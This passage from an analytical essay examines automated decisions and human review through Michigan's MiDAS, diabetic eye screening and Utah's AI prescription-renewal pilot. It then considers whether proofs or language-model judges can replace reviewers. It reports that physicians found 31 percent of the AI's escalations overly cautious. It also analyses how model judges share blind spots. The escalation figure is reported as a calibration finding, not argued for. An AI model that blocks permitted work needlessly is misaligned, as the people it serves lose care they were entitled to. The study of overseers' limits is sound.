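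Unlike Robodebt, MiDAS also decided whether people had been dishonest. It sent them a multiple-choice questionnaire that included a question about whether they had intentionally provided false information. They had ten days to reply. The agency posted many of these questionnaires to online accounts that people had no reason to check after their benefits ended. If someone didn't reply, MiDAS ruled that they had committed fraud. They then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

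A missing reply is very weak evidence of intent, since a person may have moved, forgotten a password or failed to understand the form. A mismatch between two numbers isn't much stronger evidence, because employers make mistakes too. MiDAS could detect a mismatch, but its rules treated it as proof of intent.

The agency reexamined the findings after lawsuits and complaints. Robert Charette (2018) reports the results in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

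| Fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 | Number | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Made by MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Made with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | about 70% |

An often-quoted figure of 93 percent comes from an earlier review of 22,427 of the automated findings. All of these rates cover only people whom the agency had found guilty of fraud. They don't show that MiDAS mishandled 85 or 93 percent of all unemployment claims, and they don't measure how much fraud it missed. A fraud finding could also be wrong even if the person had been overpaid, because the overpayment could have resulted from an honest mistake.

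Of these four cases, the second row comes closest to comparing the same system with and without people. The error rate was about half as high when people were involved. Some of that difference may reflect the kind of case that staff handled, since cases were not assigned at random. Even with people involved, the agency still made almost 10,000 false accusations. Staff worked from the same mismatches and unanswered questionnaires as the automated system, so restoring a person to each case would have left a large part of the problem in place.

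Lawyers for the unemployed noticed the pattern because many clients came to them with similar cases, and a federal lawsuit followed in April 2015. Later that year, after almost two years of use, the agency stopped letting MiDAS make fraud findings by itself. It refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action. Some of the accused had gone bankrupt by then.

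### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, but treatment works well if doctors find it in time. People with diabetes should therefore have regular eye examinations, but many do not. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, lets primary care clinics test for retinopathy. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the software reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that they should be tested again in a year. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

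*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the software could work without human review, which here means a specialist reading the photographs. The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and could fully analyze the results of 819. An independent reading center supplied the correct answers, using more detailed images than the software received. The researchers had set the minimum results the software had to achieve in advance.

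| Measure | Meaning | Minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of people with the disease whom the test detects | 85% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | Share of people without it whom the test clears | 82.5% | 90.7% |

Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 patients and 100 of them have the disease. At these rates, the software finds 87 and misses 13. It also refers 84 healthy people to a specialist, so almost half of its referrals are unnecessary. The specialist examines those 84 and sends them home, but nobody checks a negative result, so the 13 missed patients are the greater worry. Their next chance of being diagnosed is the test a year later, which helps because the disease usually develops slowly.

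Later studies have examined what happens in ordinary use. In a randomized trial with 164 young people (Wolf and colleagues, 2024), everyone offered the automated test at a diabetes clinic completed an eye examination, compared with 22 percent of those referred to an eye specialist in the usual way. Comparing the software's accuracy with a specialist's would miss this large benefit, because even an excellent specialist can't detect disease in a patient who never comes. But nine of the 25 patients with abnormal results did not go on to see a specialist, and the software could not help them further.

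The largest study of accuracy in routine use concerns a different system, Google's ARDA, which had screened more than 600,000 people in India by the time the study was published. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant et al., 2025) compared ARDA's results with ophthalmologists' grades for a sample of about 4,500 patients. For severe forms of the disease, both sensitivity and specificity were around 96 or 97 percent. These figures are good evidence that ARDA kept working outside a trial. They do not prove that it is better than IDx-DR, which also had to detect moderate cases, because severe disease is easier to recognize.

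Conditions in clinics can still spoil the result. In a study published in 2020, Google researchers observed an earlier version of their system in Thailand. It rejected 21 percent of 1,838 images as too poor to grade, often because nurses had taken them in badly lit rooms. Rejecting the images was medically safe, but patients then had to travel to a specialist they might not have needed.

The maker of IDx-DR has also accepted more responsibility than software companies usually do. Its founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, has argued that whoever creates an autonomous diagnostic system should be liable for its errors when a clinic uses it as intended, and the company carries malpractice insurance to cover them. The American Medical Association adopted a similar position in 2019. The clinic remains responsible for using the device properly and following up on the results. Accepting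 liability gives the company a financial reason to detect errors, which neither of the government agencies had. However, no general American statute imposes the same rule on other developers.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Doctronic, a medical chatbot company, signed an agreement in October 2025 with Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily suspend state rules to test a product. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot in January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Doctronic's system may renew a prescription that a clinician has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose. The roughly 190 permitted drugs include antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, but not controlled substances.

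The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the procedure for renewing a prescription. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label or the bottle. The system checks a national database for a more recent prescription, then asks about the illness, side effects, other drugs, allergies and overdue laboratory tests. It applies clinical guidelines to the answers and either sends a renewal to the pharmacy or escalates the case to a physician. The patient can request a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

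Under the agreement as signed, the company's physicians would check fewer renewals in each phase:

| Phase | Renewals checked | Timing of the check |
|---|---|---|
| One | All, for the first 250 patients | Before the pharmacy receives the renewal |
| Two | All, for the next 1,000 patients | After the system has issued it |
| Three | 5 to 10 percent each month | After the system has issued it |

Published accounts differ on these numbers. The signed text sets the first threshold at 250 patients in total, but as early as January, law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) gave it as 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The state has since changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions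 within that group, and only if the office approves.

The change matters because, with about 190 drugs on the list, 250 patients would have given little more than one patient per drug, and physicians might never have seen a renewal for some of them. Even if physicians found no errors in 250 prescriptions in one group, that result would be compatible with an error rate of 1.2 percent, by the 3/n rule for audits. A rarely used drug could still pass into phase two because of the results for more common drugs in its group.

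Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10 percent of cases in phase two. But the agreement requires a check of every renewal for the 1,000 patients, and the 5 to 10 percent range applies only to phase three.

Suppose one renewal in 500 contains a serious error, each patient has one renewal, and a physician recognizes every error she sees. The 250 cases in phase one would have a 39 percent chance of including at least one such error, and the 1,000 cases in phase two would have an 86 percent chance. If the system then handled 1,000 renewals a month, a monthly sample of 5 percent would have less than a 10 percent chance of including one, and a sample of 10 percent would have an 18 percent chance. Phase two is the best opportunity to discover rare errors, but by the time a physician finds one, the patient may already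 have taken the drug. Phase one protects patients but is too short to reveal much about rare errors. A long first phase would protect patients and reveal more of these errors, but it would take more of physicians' time.

#### The first five months

The state published early results in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent. A physician agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals, and for 97 percent, at least one of two physicians agreed. Of the escalations, physicians considered 69 percent appropriate and 31 percent overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, this comes to roughly:

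| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, first physician did not, second physician did | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither physician agreed | 22 |
| AI escalated, physician thought this appropriate | 193 |
| AI escalated, physician thought this overly cautious | 87 |

The 22 renewals were not necessarily dangerous. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains that a physician who disagreed wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a state update written about three months after the launch, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic's analysis rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the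 system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought its safeguards would protect typical users.

The 97 percent agreement rate was measured in a way that favored the AI. By Fierce Healthcare's account, a case went to a second physician only when the first had not approved the renewal, so the second opinion could raise the rate but not lower it. If second physicians had also examined the 655 renewals that the first had approved, and had doubts about 9 percent of them, both physicians would have approved only about 83 percent of the AI's recommendations. A better test would send a random sample of all cases to a second physician who could not see the first one's answer.

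The choice between the two figures could decide whether a system advances. The Doctronic agreement lists how often physicians agree as a benchmark but sets no minimum. The office requires at least 95 percent agreement for its newer pilots in which AI recommends treatment. Doctronic's system would miss that minimum based on the first physician's judgment but meet it under the more generous measure.

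The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, which has a commercial interest in reaching the next phase. That doesn't mean they were dishonest, and they objected to 9 percent of the renewals. The State of Utah has since begun an independent evaluation. The state's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is a sensible standard where physicians differ, as MYCIN's judges did. But the physicians judged the renewals from information that the AI had collected. If it failed to ask about a symptom, they could agree with each other and with the AI and all be wrong. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health records.

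Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more of the cases it had escalated too cautiously. That would spare some patients a wait, but the early results would then apply to an older version that sent more doubtful cases to physicians. In its data sheet, the state called the caution welcome. If the company does adjust the system, physicians should check all of the newly approved kinds of case before the system approves them on its own.

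The evidence from before the launch was even weaker. Doctronic's proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which Doctronic's treatment plans matched physicians' plans in 99.2 percent of cases. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study, and treating urgent-care patients is a different task from deciding whether a long-term drug is still suitable.

#### The medical board's objection

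On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot at once. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. It argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because a physician has to reassess the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and confirm that the drug still works.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), it pointed out that the pilot was in phase one, with a physician reviewing every renewal, and that the system must ask about the things the board had listed. It invited the board to examine the data and help assess future proposals. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

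The state's answer was right about the present risk, because a patient in phase one had a physician's approval as well as the AI's. But it did not settle the more important disagreement, which was over what evidence would justify the later phases. Carney and Tipton, writing for the American College of Physicians, urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed they were safe and effective. Their demand was narrower than the board's, and phase one could continue while researchers gathered the evidence.

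Comparing renewal decisions would miss some possible harms. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary from JAMA Health Forum, notes that physicians use an expiring prescription as an occasion to bring patients in and check on other health problems. Even a correct renewal could remove that visit. The agreement reduces this risk by limiting the number of renewals before the patient has to see a clinician. To measure the risk, the state would have to follow patients' health as well as their prescriptions.

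The commentary also criticized Doctronic's terms of service for disclaiming liability. The state has since revised the liability terms and says that patients keep their right to sue, that the company must have insurance or enough funds to cover claims, and that every renewal carries the name of a licensed physician who is accountable for it. But the agreement weakens this last assurance by committing the state's licensing division not to enforce several professional conduct rules against a physician whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. In phase three, most prescriptions would name a physician who had never seen the case.

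No public report shows that the pilot has moved beyond phase one. Press accounts of an AI renewing prescriptions "without a doctor", such as *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026), therefore describe the plan more accurately than the practice so far. The state's FAQ, updated around October 2026, still treats the move to phase two as a decision for the office. According to the FAQ, the office also removed two drugs from the list, flecainide (for irregular heartbeats) and butalbital (for headaches). The pilot's original term was to end in October, and any extension needed the office's approval.

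Meanwhile, the state has widened the program. In October, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported three more pilots that could eventually operate without human review. Utah has also authorized the company Nolla Health to diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it, which goes beyond renewing a physician's prescription.

### Comparing the four cases

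These cases can't show how often removing review does harm, because they are not a random sample. Robodebt and MiDAS are famous because they failed, and the eye test is well documented because its maker had to satisfy a regulator. An agency that removed a useless review without incident would probably attract no inquiry or headlines. The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one feature, and Utah has not yet removed its review. They are more useful for showing how particular arrangements let errors grow or kept them small.

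| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Eye screening | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Reconstruct past entitlement | Decide whether people committed fraud | Detect one disease in photographs | Renew existing prescriptions from a list |
| Test before removing review | No convincing test of averaging against payslips | No convincing test of the fraud findings | Trial with preset minimums | In progress, with physicians checking every renewal |
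| Route to a person | Hard to find at first | Appeal, if the person saw the notice | Specialist after a positive or unreadable test | Physician on request or by escalation |
| Result of silence or doubt | Debt | Fraud finding | Referral or repeat test | Escalation |
| How errors emerged | Complaints, appeals, lawsuits | Appeals, lawsuits, a later review | Comparison with expert readings | Physicians' checks in phase one |

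A narrow task helps because people can define a correct answer and test for it. Experts can grade a photograph of a retina, for example, and a study can count how often the software disagrees with them. But narrowness is not enough. Dividing an annual income by 26 is a narrow task, and the software did it without error. If the department was satisfied because the arithmetic worked, it had tested the wrong thing. It needed to check whether the result matched what people had earned in each fortnight.

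The cases differ more sharply in who bears the burden of proof. In both government systems, a person who did nothing ended up in debt or guilty of fraud. Missing information therefore led to accusations, and the people least able to answer letters suffered most. IDx-DR gives no diagnosis from an unreadable photograph, and Doctronic's system is supposed to send conflicting information to a physician. This adds expense and delay, as the patients in Thailand found, but the organization that runs the system also has to deal with some of the consequences of missing information. Robodebt could have worked the same way if the department had required a payslip before claiming any money. An unanswered letter would then have left it with an unproven suspicion, and its officers would have had a reason to look for better evidence.

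Access to a human reviewer protects people only if the reviewer can obtain new facts and change the result. Michigan's claimants could appeal, and some won, but this did little to help those who first learned of the finding when the state took their tax refund. Utah's pharmacists can object more easily because they see each renewal before the patient receives the drug, but they too are susceptible to automation bias.

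The longer an error goes undetected, the more people it affects. Michigan accumulated more than 40,000 automated fraud findings in less than two years, and Australia kept using averages for more than two and a half years after the tribunal's ruling. In both places, the evidence of errors came mostly from people who had the energy to contest the decisions. The IDx-DR trial compared the software with correct answers before clinics relied on it, and the ARDA study made the same kind of comparison while the software was in use. If Michigan had investigated 100 randomly chosen fraud findings in its first month, it would have expected to find about 85 of them wrong.

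Utah's design provides early feedback, but an organization that withdraws review in phases also needs a rule for restoring it. For its newer treatment pilots, the state says that full physician review resumes immediately after a severe adverse event or critical system failure. Doctronic's agreement leaves the response to the office, which can change or end the pilot at any time. An automatic rule would be safer, since officials who have publicly supported a program may be slow to admit that it is failing, as they were in Australia. The rule would also need a trigger for less dramatic problems, such as a fall in physicians' agreement within the monthly sample, because an unsuitable renewal may harm a patient slowly and never appear as an adverse event.

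## Can software checks take over from the human reviewer?

In the last phase of Utah's pilot, physicians are to check at most one renewal in ten, though a second program could check all of them. Whether that program could replace the physicians depends on what it compares the decisions with: the system's other rules, a written specification, or a language model's opinion.

### Checking rules against each other

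A logical check examines a knowledge base without looking at any real case. It searches for contradictions (cases where two rules give opposite results), gaps (cases that no rule decides) and unreachable rules (rules whose conditions no case can meet). Suppose the town rewrites the rules for its heating grant so that they also cover refusals:

1. IF the applicant is 67 or older, THEN the applicant is a pensioner.
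2. IF the applicant is under 67, THEN the applicant is not a pensioner.
3. IF the household's income is below 1,500 a month, THEN the household has a low income.
4. IF the household's income is 1,500 or more, THEN it does not have a low income.
5. IF the applicant is a pensioner AND the household has a low income, THEN the town pays.
6. IF either condition in rule 5 is false, THEN the town refuses.

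The software doesn't have to try every age and income, because the two limits divide all applicants into four groups:

| | Income below 1,500 | Income 1,500 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 67 or older | Pays | Refuses |
| Under 67 | Refuses | Refuses |

Every applicant belongs to exactly one group, every group gets exactly one result, and every rule applies to somebody. The rule base therefore passes all three checks for every possible applicant, but it still refuses the widow of 62, even though the regulations treat her as a pensioner.

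The check even flags the correction. If the official adds a rule that widowed applicants are pensioners from the age of 60, the widow matches both the new rule and rule 2, and the software reports a new contradiction. This is useful because rule 2 does need an exception. But the software cannot determine which of the two rules is wrong, and if the official deleted the new one, it would report no contradiction even though the original mistake remained.

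The bank's rule about employment gaps also passes because it gives each applicant one score and compares that score with one threshold. An unlawful rule does not contradict anything in the knowledge base unless someone has added the law to it.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how many errors a search for contradictions can find. They gave 15 language models pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". The search catches a model that accepts both claims but misses one that accepts only the false claim, because that model hasn't contradicted itself. When two models accepted the same false claim in their text answers, contradictions exposed between 30 and 78 percent of these errors, depending on the test. The method works least well on systems trained to be consistent,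 because nearly all their remaining errors involve no contradiction. The same is probably true of a rule base once its contradictions have been removed.

### Proving that a program meets a specification

A formal proof shows that a program meets a separate specification, an exact statement of what the program should do, on every permitted input. A small program called a kernel checks each step of the proof. The proof can come from an unreliable source, because the kernel rejects any step that does not follow. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considered writing such proofs one of the best uses for language models and wrote that he would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

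In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote such proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. These tests don't show how the program will behave on inputs they haven't tried. The project turned each test's expected result into a claim about all inputs up to a certain size.

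According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 starting points in the libraries that, on any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Assertions are checks that programmers add to catch states that should never occur. The kernel of a proof system called Rocq checked the proofs. The work took a few weeks, whereas the proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines, took experts years. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) ("Anthropic develops a technique for formally verifying existing software with AI") reports that the work also turned up hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

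The guarantee covers only a single-threaded program running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux, with a fixed amount of memory. It does not cover a server that runs the same library in several threads, or faulty hardware. More importantly for an expert system, the guarantee concerns crashes, not whether answers are correct. A library that read every date as January 1, 1970 could satisfy it, and so could a grant program that refused every widow.

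Other specifications define a program's results more fully. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One is forward secrecy, which means roughly that a thief who steals today's keys still cannot read yesterday's messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions. Because the kernel checks the proof, people only need to review the specifications and definitions, which are about 250 times shorter. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and a proof counted only if it met the approved version. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a similar proof, also produced with expert guidance, for the more common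 x86 processors.

### When the specification is wrong

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written by two members of a verification company, gives an example of a false statement that became provable. If 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 9 × 5 = 45. Researchers gave a translation model the deliberately wrong claim that the answer is 51 and asked for a version in the proof language Lean. The model added a condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, because 3^1 = 3 and 3^2 = 9. The premise is therefore impossible, and anything follows from an impossible premise, including the answer 51. A kernel would correctly accept the proof.

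Such mismatches are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which 89.5 percent of an agent's graduate-level mathematical statements compiled in Lean, but only 60.5 percent were faithful to the original. They also describe a case in which Claude was asked to model Etcd, a data-storage program that uses a method called Raft. Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

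A faulty program can also cause errors in the specification that a model writes for it. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that only about a quarter of faulty programs received a model-written specification that was both valid in form and consistent with the written requirements. The models often described what the program did, including its mistakes. This resembles the circularity in Straub's pipeline, where one model writes both the rules and the examples for testing them.

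Comparing a formal account with the system it describes can find some of these mismatches. According to OpenNET, Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it followed a formal account of Python's behavior. The team then ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both this interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed 99.95 percent of the time and differed on roughly 850 programs. The differences were known edge cases, so the formal account was very good. But the team needed the standard interpreter to establish that, and the town's regulations have no equivalent to test against.

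### Translating a written policy into logic

Amazon sells a service that applies this kind of logic to written policies, such as a staff handbook or a lender's guidelines. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes how the service extracts rules and variables from a document the customer uploads, writes them in formal logic, and tests a chatbot's draft answers against those rules.

For the heating grant, the variables would include age, income and whether the town pays. Suppose a chatbot tells a man of 70 with an income of 1,400 that he will not get the grant. The service translates this into age = 70, income = 1,400, grant = no, and finds that the rules imply the opposite. This logical step is reliable and can identify the rule that the answer broke. Translating the policy and the answer into logic is less certain. If an applicant writes that she has "about 1,450 left after rent",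 the result depends on whether the policy counts income before rent, and perhaps on what "about" means.

People check the translation at several points. They write or approve test questions with known answers, and since early 2026 they can compare each extracted rule with its source passage, a feature introduced in AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026). Newer software diagnoses failed tests and proposes corrections to the logic, but AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* tells customers, "You approve every change before it takes effect." The references are most helpful for checking existing rules. To find a missing rule, like the one for widows, a reviewer has to search the document for passages that no rule cites.

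AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) claims up to 99 percent accuracy in detecting correct responses. The later post on refinement limits this claim to cases where the translation from ordinary language into logic is unambiguous, which excludes many of the cases where a town would most want a reviewer. The service is still a considerable improvement on reading chatbot answers one at a time, because an official who corrects a rule corrects every later check that uses it.

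### Language models as judges

Many questions have no specification because nobody can say exactly what a good answer is. In those cases, developers often have one language model judge the output of another. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance*, a repost of Amazon's marketing, objects that one probabilistic system cannot give a formal guarantee about another. That is true, but human reviewers give no formal guarantee either, so it is more useful to compare the error rates of model judges and human reviewers.

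*Expert Versus Metric-Based Evaluation* (Balsamski, Kanclerz and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's scores with those of an expert panel for five chatbots' answers to 113 questions about admission to a Polish university. The model came closer to the experts than two measures of text similarity did, but its scores differed significantly from theirs. For example, it rated two of the chatbots at 0.66, where the experts' result was 0.598. A current model would probably do better, but the one in the study had reference answers to compare with, which a model judging new cases would lack.

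*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) gives error rates for a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which wrote specifications for 527 programming problems and then judged them itself. The researchers had also run each specification on test cases.

| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Tests found no fault (336) | 310 | 26 |
| Tests found a fault (191) | 49 | 142 |

The judge caught 74 percent of the faulty specifications and objected to 8 percent of the others. The experts who checked EduPanel's ratings caught 44 percent of planted errors, with a similar rate of false alarms. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but these results don't suggest that a person would have done better than the model. The true figures may be somewhat worse than those in the table. *VerusEval* (2026) points out that test cases cover only sampled behavior, so some of the 336 may contain faults that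 no test reached.

Suppose a judge with these rates checked 1,000 loan decisions, 20 of which were wrong. It would flag about 91, including 15 of the 20 errors. The bank could send those 91 to a loan officer and skip human review of the other 909, which would contain about five errors. That would cut the officer's reading by about nine tenths. An obvious next step is to replace the officer with a second model.

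### Do two models make the same mistakes?

Suppose there are 1,000 wrong decisions, and each of two checkers misses 10 percent of them. The first misses 100. If the second checker's mistakes are independent of the first's, it misses 10 of those 100, so the pair misses 1 percent. But if the second misses 60 percent of what the first missed, 60 errors get past both, or 6 percent. Each checker still misses 10 percent overall, so testing them separately would not reveal the difference.

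Gorbett and colleagues give the general formula. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of errors that the two checkers miss, and ρ is the correlation between their misses (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always coincide, when the rates are equal), then:

share missed by both = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With both rates at 10 percent, this becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation | Errors that both miss |
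|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 0.56 | 6.0% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

The values 0.26 (the average for models from different families) and 0.36 (the average for models from the same family) come from a test in which Gorbett and colleagues read models' internal activity instead of their text. They found almost no practical benefit from choosing a judge from a different developer, although this is common advice and the table suggests a modest benefit. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8 percent of the false claims, compared with 8.9 percent for two models from different families. With a second way of reading the models, the mixed pairs accepted slightly more. Each model's accuracy mattered about as much as how different the models were.

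Other studies instead measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested 71 models and found that pairs of models did so 60 percent of the time on multiple-choice questions where chance would give 33 percent. (The 60 percent in the example was the chance that the second checker misses an error at all.) A model acting as judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake, so it gave too much credit to models weaker than itself.

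Polling more models doesn't solve the problem. On a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5. Part of that gap arises because the weaker models also vote. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote doesn't show which one. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

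*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that when models from three companies forecast events, their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The human range comes from earlier research on other questions. Some events surprise everybody, so the choice of events may explain part of the difference.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when they come from different companies. But more accurate models also make fewer errors, so a pair of them can still miss less. Two checkers that each miss 10 percent, with a correlation of 0.3 between their misses, jointly miss 3.7 percent. If better versions each miss 2 percent with a correlation of 0.6, they jointly miss only 1.2 percent. The pair improves, but by less than the individual scores suggest.

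By the same arithmetic, a mediocre human reviewer can add more than a second model. A person who misses half of all errors, independently of the first checker, reduces the share missed by both checkers from 10 percent to 5. The second model in the example, which misses only 10 percent by itself, reduces it to 6. The person's advantage disappears if they see the model's verdict first and tend to agree with it, so it requires the separate judgments described earlier.

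### The case for replacement

Software can check all of the bank's 10,000 decisions in the same way, while human reviewers tire and grow less careful when they rarely find errors. Human reviewers often miss half the errors or more, and on some diagnostic tasks models working alone have outperformed the physicians who were supposed to correct them. Software checks are also cheap enough to repeat after every change to the rules.

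Software might even do better than a human reviewer at checking the bank's rule about employment gaps. Every night, a program could compare refusals of women and men under each rule, using all 10,000 decisions instead of a sample.

But somebody had to choose sex as one of the groups to compare, and somebody has to decide how large a difference is acceptable when a rule does predict defaults. A language model could propose the groups and draft the legal argument, and it might well do both better than the bank's staff. The objection that models cannot judge such questions competently is getting weaker as they improve.

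Another objection applies however good the models are. Choosing between wrongly paying a few people and wrongly refusing a few is a decision about what the town wants, and the council answers to residents for it. Even if a model correctly predicts the council's choice, the prediction does not commit the council to anything or give a refused applicant anyone to hold responsible. Similarly, lecture notes from MIT (2026) say that Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but that a person remains responsible for whether it is the intended statement.

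A proof could have shown that Robodebt's software averaged every recipient's income exactly as specified. The debts would have been just as unlawful.

Auditors must also decide when to accept a machine's output as evidence. Loumachi, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *AI in control*, derived six criteria from cybersecurity law and standards, including that an auditor can trace a result to its sources and follow the reasoning. Rule-based methods meet most of the criteria by design, while generative models need outside controls to meet them. The paper analyses legal texts and types of system, but does not test how often rule-based or generative systems are right. Its analysis gives more support to having a language model draft rules for an engine to apply than to having the model decide directly.

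Even where people keep the final say, software can make their work easier by giving them concrete cases to judge. Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that a person can easily confirm a bug report, while a claim that a whole system is correct depends on definitions that are hard to check. A council member who could not follow a formal specification could still understand "these rules refuse a widow of 62 with an income of 1,000" and decide whether the council intended that.

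### Where truth is cheap to test

Mathematics is where software checks have gone furthest in replacing human reviewers. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced a complete, computer-checked proof of 13 million lines, which Claude had written in 11 days, largely on its own. People took months to check Andrew Wiles's original 129-page proof. Nobody needs to read the new one, because software has checked it. The theorem fits on one line, so a reader can easily confirm that the proof is about the right statement.

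Cryptography is nearly as favorable for software checks, because experts have already published exact standards. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes turning such a standard into a formal specification and proving that the code follows it. Ordinary software is more mixed. A crash is easy to detect, but a shop's software keeps running when it lets customers use the same voucher twice. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with faults like the voucher error, which rarely trigger automatic detectors and break rules that developers never wrote down.

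| Field | Test of a result | Cost | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Proof checker | Low | Whether the statement is the intended one |
| Cryptographic code | Proof against a published standard | Low once the standard is in formal form | Whether the standard is secure |
| Crashes in software | Running the program, or a proof | Low | Wrong results without a crash |
| Medical diagnosis | Further tests, expert readings | High, sometimes with long delays | Whether treatment is worth its side effects |
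| Loans | Repayment | Low, but takes years | Refused applicants, lawfulness |
| Benefit claims | Verified facts and the regulations | An official's time | What the regulations mean in unclear cases |
| Accusations of fraud | Evidence of intent | A hearing | Often the truth itself |

The fields that expert systems were built for are mostly in the lower half of the table, but some parts of them can move up. Specialists can establish the correct grade for a retinal photograph in advance, and a payslip shows a fortnight's pay. Once the town has defined "income" and "pensioner", software can check every grant against those definitions. An official has to look again only when the definitions change or an applicant says that they do not fit her.
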